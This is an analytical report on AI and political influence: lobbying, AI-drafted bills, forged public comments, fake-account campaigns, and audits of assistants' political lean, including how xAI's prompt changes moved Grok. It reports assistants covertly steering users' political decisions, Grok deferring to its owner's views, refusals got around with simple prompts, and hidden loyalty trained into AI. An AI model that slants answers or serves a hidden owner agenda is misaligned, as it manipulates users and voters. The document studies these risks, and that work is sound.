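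Sledge's sources think the networks avoided close races because they realised how much the public had turned against AI. Spending on safe seats also makes sense for a donor who wants access, because although it can't change who wins, it may help the donor get a meeting with someone who is certain to be in office. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, which it can use to reward or threaten lawmakers before the next election.

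## AI in lobbying, public comments and issue campaigns

AI can now do much of a lobbyist's desk work cheaply, including tracking bills, researching their effects and drafting amendments. It can also write any number of letters for constituents to send. It can help someone prepare for a meeting with a lawmaker but can't secure the meeting.

In an early demonstration in 2023, the researcher John Nay had a GPT-3.5 model, far less capable than today's models, read about bills in Congress, judge whether each one mattered to a particular company, and draft a letter to the sponsor if it did. The model judged relevance more accurately than a rule of calling every bill irrelevant. An older model had failed to beat that rule.

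Good figures on how many lobbying firms, companies and non-profits use AI for these tasks are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from the officials who receive the output.

### Who fixes the drafts

Congressional staffers and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, according to a summary of a Politico investigation (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Four staffers involved in drafting told Politico that this was becoming routine in the House. The drafts go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into usable legal text. Someone who had advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves. That is one anonymous person's judgement, and better models may make fewer of the small errors that cause the extra work.

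The office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 2023–24 Congress. At that rate, each of its present 78 attorneys would have to produce more than 300 documents a year. Gizmodo reported that requests in 2025 were 72% higher than two years earlier. AI may not be the main reason, since the number of amendments had been growing for years.

A group without a lawyer can now use AI to draft a bill for a lawmaker, and public employees in the House's drafting office will correct it for free. This helps poorer groups as long as the office can keep up. If a queue builds up, groups with lawyers may regain an advantage because their drafts need less work. But a shortage of drafts was never the main obstacle to changing the law. House members introduced only about one bill for every three that the office prepared, and Congress passes few of the bills introduced.

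Meeting policymakers in person is still expensive, and even an excellent chatbot doesn't help a tenants' group pay for it. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin, Texas, at industry expense to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI rules, and some of the aides worked for lawmakers with leading roles on AI policy.

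AI companies have the best access to the technology, but they are hiring more human lobbyists. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that their spending on lobbyists jumped in the third quarter of 2026. They faced a greater threat of regulation, so they may have wanted more lobbying of every kind. Still, if AI could replace most of what lobbyists do, these companies should have been among the first to cut back.

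### Machine-written letters to state legislators

A letter to a lawmaker carries some weight because writing it takes effort, which suggests the writer cares about the issue. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes how Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could fake this signal. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and had GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, write more based on the students' examples. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

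Legislators replied to the AI letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students' letters. Response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. The AI letters did slightly better on education, though that difference could easily be due to chance. They did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by no more than about 4 points.

The students' letters were also fake, since no real constituent had sent them. The experiment therefore shows that AI could forge mail almost as well as the students could, but it doesn't show how either kind of letter compares with genuine ones. A reply is also a weak measure of influence, because an office can answer a letter without changing its position.

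Some forgeries contained mistakes that showed they were fake. One email introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Today's models would rarely make that mistake, but a legislator with a small district may still notice that the supposed author doesn't live there.

Later research has turned to how AI-written mail affects the public. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) proposes testing whether Americans see less point in writing to their representatives once they know that AI can write such letters. If they do, genuine letters could become rarer as well as less trusted.

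### Fake comments before chatbots

Government agencies often invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and people were forging these comments long before ChatGPT. In 2017 the US communications regulator received 21.7 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. According to Kreps and Kriner's Brookings article, an organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them. One college student who supported net neutrality generated 7 million with an automated script.

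One student nearly matched an organised campaign, so cheap forgery doesn't necessarily favour whoever has more money. Only 6% of the comments were unique, which made the manipulation easy to spot. A language model can word every comment differently, removing the most obvious sign of fraud whether the forger is rich or poor.

### Twenty thousand comments about gas heaters

The best-known recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. The agency expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract only a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 opposing these rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises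 an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

Agency staff contacted 172 people named on the comments to check whether they had sent them. Five replied, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Two confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing about their comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also noticed that several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written.

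It's unclear whether AI played any part. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. An adviser at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If each comment came from a different person, no more than 4% of them responded. That is higher than the 1% to 2% typical of campaign texts, but believable for a question about the cost of people's own heating. Many of the comments may therefore have been genuine, even though a paid campaign prompted them.

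Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign or what it cost. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. This connection justifies asking whether the gas company paid for the campaign, but it isn't evidence that it did.

Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". Agency insiders also told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. However, Klink says that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and the local federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. The rules would have passed if two board members had switched sides, so the emails could have decided the result, but so could several of the other pressures.

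The rules' supporters could send mass emails too. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, ran a page called *Tell SoCal regulators* that asked people to urge the same agency to resist the gas industry. Klink's side, however, had a paid firm with a large database of people to contact.

### The letters in the Bay Area

A smaller campaign targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator, which was considering rules to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. At least 85 letters came from a software company hired by the Bay Area Council, a business group, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The software, Speak4, includes AI features. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf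 campaign* (Sierra Club, 2026).

The regulator's staff later proposed delaying the rules by a year, after what they took to be local opposition. Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer questions about the money's purpose. The *Chronicle* had exposed the forged emails by March, before that quarter began, so the donation probably didn't pay for them, though it may have supported later work against the rules.

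A couple of interns could write 85 letters in a few days, so a campaign of this size could easily be run without AI. These cases are better evidence that small public bodies are easy to mislead than that AI has made it much cheaper to mislead them. A local board that usually hears from ten people has little experience distinguishing real public anger from a paid campaign.

### Fake accounts and paid influencers backing Nvidia

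The chipmaker Nvidia has lobbied against tighter export controls, which limit the AI chips American companies can sell to China. In November 2026, two investigations uncovered online campaigns that supported Nvidia's position. Model Republic, a news site run by the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, published both investigations.

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They had posted thousands of times since November 2025, mostly about export controls. Dozens of them replied to Chris McGuire, a leading advocate of the controls, more than 100 times in total. The investigation traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed.

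The network appears to have promoted messages for various clients over several years, and it also supports one side in Sudan's civil war. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find their source. The posts alone don't show who paid for them, since investors and other chip companies could also gain from looser controls.

The number of posts measures the effort put into the campaign, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Many of the replies to lawmakers were insults such as "peabrains", which are unlikely to have persuaded them. The accounts might still have made support for Nvidia look more common than it was, or discouraged critics from speaking up. When Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, drew public criticism in November, six accounts defended him in nearly the same words. A chatbot could easily have varied the wording, making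 such a network harder to find.

Almost anyone can afford fake support of this kind. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies information warfare, spent €252 on a test campaign and got 206,234 views and 17,442 fake comments. Even if the whole sum is counted against the comments, each one cost less than 1.5 cents. But AI may increase the volume of such material more than its quality. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a study mainly of influence operations linked to governments, found that AI-made content was easy to produce in bulk but often poor.

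The second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers on X, real people with real followers, had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly took the AI industry's side. The evidence is a shared system of tracking links that leads back to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or other action. The company declined to comment.

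Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named a sponsor, Build American AI, which has ties to major donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. Urban Legend works for many clients, some with conflicting aims, so readers can't infer from that one disclosure who paid for the posts supporting Nvidia.

AI may have written some of the material on the sites the influencers promoted. On one site, Lyceum, every unsigned policy editorial from the first two months was tied to an Urban Legend campaign. According to a rating that Model Republic cites, AI largely wrote the site's other editorials. Such ratings can be wrong, and they don't measure whether the AI text was more persuasive than a human writer's would have been.

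The influencers had a combined 14 million followers, according to *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026). Far fewer people may have read the message, because some people follow several of the influencers and most followers miss any given post. Urban Legend needs to count clicks to pay its influencers, so it probably has much better figures on how many people responded.

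A burst of similar posts by influencers in January 2026 shows that such campaigns may achieve little. The posts began the day after President Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so they can't have caused that decision. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found signs of a coordinated effort to stop a bill that would block such sales. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, noticed that the influencers had all made the same spelling error and publicly accused them of taking money to copy Nvidia's talking points.

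Large companies can also contact senior government officials directly, which few small organisations could do. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia's general counsel phoned an undersecretary at the Commerce Department about an investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre firm in Singapore. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that after the call, investigators faced restrictions and had to send any requests to Nvidia through the undersecretary. This doesn't prove that the call caused the restrictions, and Nvidia may have had ordinary reasons to ask about the case.

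### Cheap expertise and distrusted letters

AI could help poorer groups by giving them research they couldn't otherwise afford. But these groups often have more supporters than money, so AI could also hurt them by making officials distrust letters and comments. Which effect is larger depends on how much officials discount those letters and comments.

In an invented example, a tenants' group and a property company both try to influence a city official, and one unit of influence equals one letter the official trusts. The tenants send 300 letters. The company sends only 50, but it also has an analyst's report worth 100 units and a lobbyist whose meetings are worth 200.

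| Situation | Tenants' influence | Company's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 | 350 |
| AI gives the tenants an equally good report | 400 | 350 |
| The official also discounts all letters by 90% | 130 | 305 |
| The official also halves the value of all reports | 80 | 255 |

The free report puts the tenants ahead, but they then lose most of the value of their letters and end up much further behind than when they started. This can happen without the company forging anything, because the official only has to suspect that letters might be fake. In this example, AI narrows the company's original lead of 50 only if letters keep more than 60% of their value.

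Kreps and Kriner expected officials to become more sceptical, and some have. Kevin McCabe, an Alaska state legislator, argues in *Arguing with the machine* that representatives shouldn't become the "unpaid debate partner" of somebody else's chatbot. He thinks conscientious legislators are the most vulnerable, because they feel they should answer everyone.

In the documented cases, though, officials seem to have been too trusting rather than too suspicious. State legislators replied to messages written by GPT-3 about as often as to those written by students, and the Bay Area regulator's staff proposed a delay partly in response to letters that some of the people named as senders had never seen. As long as officials remain this trusting, forged letters help whichever side is willing to send them.

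Those with money can still get away with forgery more easily because they can hire intermediaries. A student can generate millions of comments, but the campaigns in California and the posts supporting Nvidia went through consultants, software firms or marketing companies, which made it hard to tell who had paid. A company that hires an intermediary may not know what was done in its interest, whereas a union that forged letters itself would risk its reputation with its members.

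### What officials could trust instead

The discounting argument favours the rich only if officials replace letters with something money can buy. Kreps and Kriner recommend opinion polls and town meetings, and neither necessarily helps a company. A good poll counts a tenant's view as much as a landlord's. Going to a meeting takes time for everyone, and a large group can send more people than a rich one with few supporters. About 250 people joined the southern California board's meeting in person or online, and many supported the rules. Poorer people may find it harder to take an afternoon off, but a tenants' group can fill a council chamber more easily than it can hire a lobbyist.

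However, officials may not choose the fairest replacement. Donors already get meetings with more senior people, as the CREDO experiment showed, and talking to a familiar lobbyist is easier than organising a poll. *Disagreement driven disengagement?* (Schiff 2026) found some evidence that local policymakers are more willing to respond through channels they think their supporters use. If so, they might be quickest to distrust the channels their opponents rely on.

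Nobody seems to have tested whether cheap forgery makes access more valuable. A new version of the CREDO experiment could test this by reminding a random half of congressional offices, before requesting meetings, that AI can imitate constituents' letters. If the discounting argument is right, donors should have a larger advantage in those offices.

Expert analysis should hold its value better than letters. A letter matters because it shows that a real person cares, so a forged one is worthless. An official can check a calculation about rents or air pollution without knowing who sent it. But too many reports could overwhelm an office, just as letters do. An essay from the Brennan Center warns of an arms race in which interest groups generate comments with AI and agencies use their own technology to deal with them, but agencies learn nothing new about what the public wants.

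The argument that cheap expertise helps poorer groups is therefore stronger for technical questions than for questions about what the public wants. A small charity that finds an error in an agency's cost estimate can now use AI to make a professional case for correcting it. The evidence so far shows that outside groups are producing more drafts, but not that poorer groups are winning more often. None of the campaigns described here involved a poor group using AI to change a policy.

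## Owning the AI system as a route to political influence

Even if every campaign could use the same AI tools, the company that runs a popular assistant would have its own political influence. That influence comes from what the assistant says about politics by default, which positions it will argue on request, and which users it refuses to answer.

Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asks, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University. One company has most of that audience. In user data from the marketing firm Evertune (*What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*), 70% to 85% of the people who asked AI about the parties or the midterms asked ChatGPT.

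If 8% of adults ask AI about the election and three quarters of them use the same assistant, that assistant reaches about 16 million people. If slanted answers changed the vote of one in 100 (an invented figure), the supplier would gain about 160,000 votes. Winning that many votes through television advertising in Senate races would cost roughly $32 million. If 40% of adults asked, the equivalent cost would be $160 million. Most of those votes would fall in races that aren't close.

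### What media owners have achieved

Television is the closest measured precedent. Fox News, a conservative cable channel, launched in 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns that had the channel by 2000 with similar towns that didn't. Where Fox was available, Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points of the presidential vote. A campaign would need to air over 2,000 more television ads than its opponent to gain 0.4 points, at the rate Sides and colleagues estimate.

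In *Bias in Cable News*, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) estimated Fox News's effect on voting by using the fact that people watch low-numbered channels slightly more. Where Fox's channel number led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share among those viewers rose by 0.3 points. They also estimated that removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican presidential vote by about half a point in 2000 and by more than 6 points in 2008. The 2008 figure is less certain because it comes from a model of how viewers' opinions develop over the years.

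Those studies can't separate the owner's wishes from the audience's, since Fox may have offered what its viewers already wanted. A change of owner is more informative. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Martin and Joshua McCrain studied local television stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. Afterwards the stations gave about a quarter more time to national politics, and their coverage moved to the right compared with other stations in the same markets. They also lost a few viewers, so Sinclair doesn't seem to have made the changes to suit its audience.

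An AI company could act faster than Sinclair, because one instruction can reach every user at once. But most conversations with an assistant have nothing to do with politics, while Fox viewers watch political coverage, often for hours a week. Television viewers also all see the same broadcast, which makes a slant easier to notice and discuss.

### The political lean of today's assistants

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares models with American voters by giving both the same survey questions. Every model leaned Democratic, though they looked more moderate next to members of Congress. Much of the lean seems to come from post-training. The researchers tested three model families before and after that stage, and all three moved from near the political centre to near the average strong Democrat.

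Developers control post-training, but a slant that appears at that stage may not be deliberate. The model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings reflect the raters' own judgements.

In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Elon Musk's Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of 479 US races, three times per race. When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026). Both models refused to choose in about a quarter of their answers.

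Convovo used the developer interface and told the models not to hedge. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, and that OpenAI replied that the test doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users see. Parikh got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps then gave recommendations that largely matched the earlier ones. So the models still have a preference when the apps refuse to answer, and it could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most.

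A supplier's business deals may also affect which sources its AI system cites. Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

The Princeton audit is closer to ordinary use. In the last days before the midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, both with the assistant's memory of past conversations switched on and with it off. Two other AI models rated the answers, with no labels showing which used memory. They found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

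Turning on memory moved answers towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, but the effect was much larger in some conversations. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote Democratic with it on. These results are preliminary, and a slant towards each user's own side doesn't clearly help either party. But they mean a company can change the political information people receive by adjusting a feature that most users wouldn't think of as political.

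### Who gets an answer

Refusals can be selective. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, randomly varying the views the user revealed before asking a direct question. The table shows how the systems responded when the user asked whether abortion should be legal and then pressed for an answer.

| System | Answers that took no position | Positions in the remaining answers |
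|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | Liberal with liberals, moderate with strong conservatives |
| DeepSeek | 76% | Liberal, except with strong conservatives |
| Mistral | 78% | Liberal with everyone |
| Grok | 85% | Near the middle with strong liberals, firmly against legal abortion with strong conservatives |
| Claude | 92% | Mostly moderate, and mainly given to strong conservatives |
| Gemma | 100% | None |

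Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. The last column is based on few answers for the systems that usually refused, so the exact pattern may not hold.

All six systems readily gave opinions on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and adapted them to the user's taste. Since they can give opinions, their restraint on abortion must come from how developers built them. On climate change and Nazism, most systems kept the same position whatever the user believed.

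Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok. The older one accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, and the newer one only conservatives. Grok's average position stayed about the same, so a test that measured only the average would have missed the change. Users probably wouldn't notice it either, since they see only their own conversations.

### How xAI changed Grok

Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's politics. Many of the changes were to its system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation.

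In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had acted without approval, Fortune (2025) reported. In May, another change to the prompt led Grok to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes. xAI removed that instruction too.

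Other changes followed Musk's public complaints. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his concerns, according to WBUR (2025).

The *New York Times* tested whether such cases formed a pattern. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using the different system prompts that xAI had published over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 2025 prompt, but blamed the left when given the early July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect".

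By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). The business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. Prompts are therefore a quick but imprecise way to change a model's politics. The "politically incorrect" instruction preceded a burst of antisemitic posts in which Grok praised Hitler, and xAI had to apologise.

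An AI system may follow its owner's views without being instructed to. The Decoder reported that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering, most likely because it connected xAI with Musk and treated his views as a guide. xAI says it has stopped this.

xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version was more conservative for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The gap between its biographies of liberal and conservative politicians was also about twice as wide as Wikipedia's, perhaps because Grok writes about politicians in the voice of their supporters. The software can't fully separate taking a politician's side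 from describing their positions.

Koch and Posztos also checked whether the encyclopedia's biographies were slanted to support Musk's campaign spending. Republicans in races where his super PAC had spent at least $100,000 got slightly more conservative biographies than Republicans in similar races without its money, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 58 candidates, the test could have missed a small effect.

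*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to judge the neutrality of articles about members of government. Grokipedia was favourable to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and even Grok rated Grokipedia's content as biased. This bias could affect people who never visit the site, because other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

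### Does a slanted assistant change minds?

We can't infer how much an assistant influences people from its political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports an experiment that measures influence separately. About 1,500 Americans had three-minute conversations with models about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. The researchers chose the most liberal and most conservative models on each subject, then told some to argue their side and others only to stay on topic.

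When the models were not told to argue a side, they had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). Telling them to argue one added 10.6 points. A mild political bias from training may therefore matter much less than the audits suggest, while an owner who orders the assistant to argue a side could change many opinions.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that hidden instructions can also shift users' political decisions. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans an assistant based on GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants divided a city's budget and asked the assistant for feedback. Democrats with a conservative assistant cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with a liberal assistant cut public safety's share by 6.6 points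 and raised education's by 5.0.

By contrast, covert argument barely moved opinion in the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, perhaps because the subject rarely came up. In the budget task, participants had to ask the assistant about a political decision. An owner's influence is probably greatest when people ask for advice about something they know little about, such as a race for state treasurer or an obscure ballot measure.

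These experiments are too short to show what years of using the same assistant would do. The estimated effect of Fox News was much larger by 2008 than in 2000, and an assistant's effect might also grow with time.

### What suppliers allow campaigns to do

Suppliers also decide which customers may use their models for politics. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned political campaigning and lobbying. A month earlier, Anthropic had relaxed a similar ban to allow ordinary political content, while still forbidding deception and voter targeting.

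The models don't reliably refuse requests that violate such bans. When Chen and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue about immigration and the minimum wage in August 2025, all four complied in every conversation. A company that wants to keep campaigns out therefore has to find their accounts, and it could look harder for some campaigns than for others. A ban on campaigning by customers also doesn't stop the company from using its own models to campaign.

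Advertising could let suppliers sell their influence openly. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks an ad in ChatGPT talk to the business's own agent, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. If a chatbot company offered this to campaigns, it would be selling access to voters who are already typing, which is what campaigns find hardest to get. The richest campaigns could then outbid the rest. Advertising rules can also change quickly. OpenAI changed its rules for ads in ChatGPT four times between March and August 2026, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

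Governments can also pressure AI companies. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* describes how the Trump administration has used executive orders and federal buying power to push these companies away from what it calls "woke" ideology. An assistant's owner may therefore share control of its politics with whichever government is its biggest customer.

### From AI wealth to AI policy

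The influence of AI suppliers is part of a larger worry that AI could concentrate power and then help those who gain it to keep it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces much of that work, they have less reason to do so. People who gain economic power from AI can also use that power to shape laws and culture in ways that give them more.

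*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the non-profit Forethought, warns of a more sudden route to power, in which the head of an AI company could secretly train its systems, including ones that the government or army later uses, to be loyal to him or her. Such loyalty would be much harder to find than a line in Grok's prompt.

Part of this argument is that AI profits pay for political spending, which wins favourable rules that protect those profits. The industry is clearly putting money into politics through super PACs and lobbyists, though some of the largest donors are investors who were rich before the AI boom.

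It is much less certain whether the money wins favourable rules. Lawmakers' votes moved towards the views of richer constituents after *Citizens United*, and lobbying can be profitable even when it barely changes a bill's chances of passing. But the AI super PACs achieved little in their most expensive races in 2026, and there is no good estimate of how much the industry's spending has changed AI policy.

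Looser export controls would clearly benefit Nvidia by letting it sell more chips. Light regulation of AI models helps established companies, but it also helps the start-ups that compete with them. Strict rules might protect a large company better if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

Even if every part of the loop works, it can be too weak to matter. Its strength is the share of extra profit that a company spends on politics, multiplied by the extra profit each political dollar brings:

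*total extra profit = first gain ÷ (1 − share spent × return per dollar)*

If a company gains $100 million, spends 1% of it on politics, and makes $10 in profit for each dollar spent, that $1 million of spending brings in $10 million. The company then spends 1% of that, or $100,000, which brings in another $1 million, and so on. The table shows the results for different invented numbers, before subtracting the political spending.

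| Share of extra profit spent on politics | Extra profit per political dollar | Total from a first gain of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $111 million |
| 1% | $20 | $125 million |
| 5% | $10 | $200 million |
| 10% | $10 | Grows without limit |

If cheaper persuasion doubled the return from $10 to $20, the loop would add $25 million instead of $11 million. That is a real advantage but far from runaway growth. In practice, returns would fall as the company spent more, so even the last row would level off. The broader argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on this calculation, because governments could come to need citizens less even if political spending produced no return.

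### What could limit a supplier's power

Competition is the most obvious limit on an owner's influence. If ChatGPT favours Democrats and Grok favours Republicans, their effects partly cancel out, as those of opposing television ads do, though far from completely, because many more people ask ChatGPT about politics than ask Grok. The AI industry's two super PAC networks also work against each other.

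Anyone can run and modify open models, so a campaign can use one if a supplier refuses to work with it. Open models protect voters less than they protect campaigns, because most voters will keep using the assistant they already know. A slant in that assistant would affect them even if more neutral ones were available.

Public hostility may be a stronger limit. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic policies on which the participants disagreed with most economists. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, next to a politician from the other side. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% and led participants to argue back more. The share who completely reversed their view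 fell from 34% to 22%.

Nearly three quarters of the average effect remained after people were warned, so knowing about a bias doesn't make people immune to it. But a company could also lose customers. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, partly in response to political donations by AI companies and their executives. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, losing even a small share could cost more than the votes would be worth. An owner with strong political views might accept that loss, as Sinclair accepted a smaller audience.

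Journalists and users can also expose a slant, as they repeatedly did with xAI's Grok, and the company sometimes reversed a change soon after they pointed it out. Their success depended partly on xAI publishing Grok's prompts. When a company keeps its prompts secret, or builds the slant in during training, outsiders can examine only the assistant's answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a way to detect steering from answers alone. The researchers rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and their results suggest that the method works on long, realistic prompts like this one. Comparing answers from before and after can reveal a change in an assistant, but not a slant it had from the start.

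## Which rules could lower the political return to wealth

Competition and bad publicity can restrain an AI company, but they do little about a rich customer who uses AI to campaign. Governments can limit what rich people spend on politics, give everyone else money to spend on it, or make paid persuasion less effective.

Rules that make persuasion harder can hurt the poorer side more. In the first section's example, a fixed cost of $800,000 increased the rich campaign's lead from 10:1 to 46:1. A rule that requires lawyers, audits or registration has the same effect, because a super PAC can easily afford to comply, while a tenants' group may give up. A spending limit narrows the lead because it restricts only those who would otherwise exceed it.

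### Spending limits

Brazil's Congress capped spending in mayoral elections in 2015, after a huge corruption scandal. In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017) used a quirk in how the caps were set. Each town's limit was the higher of R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the most any candidate there had spent in the previous election. Officials then raised the R$100,000 limits by 8% for inflation and the others by 34%, so very similar towns on either side of the dividing line had limits that differed by about a quarter.

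A 25% lower limit attracted 9% more candidates, and the average candidate was 40% less wealthy. It also cut mayors' re-election rate by 11 percentage points.

Spending limits in Brazil held incumbents back more than their challengers, because incumbents found it easier to raise money. People often object that limits do the opposite and protect incumbents, whom voters already know. Avis and colleagues estimate that halving the limit from R$100,000 to R$50,000 would reduce the average incumbent's vote share by 6 percentage points. The loss would be only 3 points if no new candidates entered, as they suggest would happen in a two-party system, so the effect might be smaller in the United States.

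The limits changed who ran and who won, but the published version, *Money and Politics* (2022), found no significant short-run improvement in education or health.

British evidence is consistent with this. Fouirnaies (2016), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, studied more than 58,000 parliamentary candidates since 1885, using reforms that changed the limits in rural and urban seats by different amounts. Raising the limit by £100,000 in 2018 prices led to 0.3 fewer candidates per seat and increased incumbents' share of money and votes by 10 to 15 percentage points. But the average limit was only £38,000, so an increase of £10,000 would be more typical. If the effect is proportional, that would raise incumbents' shares by 1 to 1.5 points.

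Higher limits also helped the parties with more money. For each extra £1 in the limit, Conservative and Liberal candidates spent about 70 pence more on average, and Labour candidates only 30 pence more. The published version, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), extends the data to 2019 and confirms that higher limits favour incumbents and disadvantage Labour.

A limit on campaign spending has no effect if candidates never reach it. British candidates spent an average of 75% of the legal maximum between 1885 and 1911, but only about a third in recent years, according to CEPR, a network of economists.

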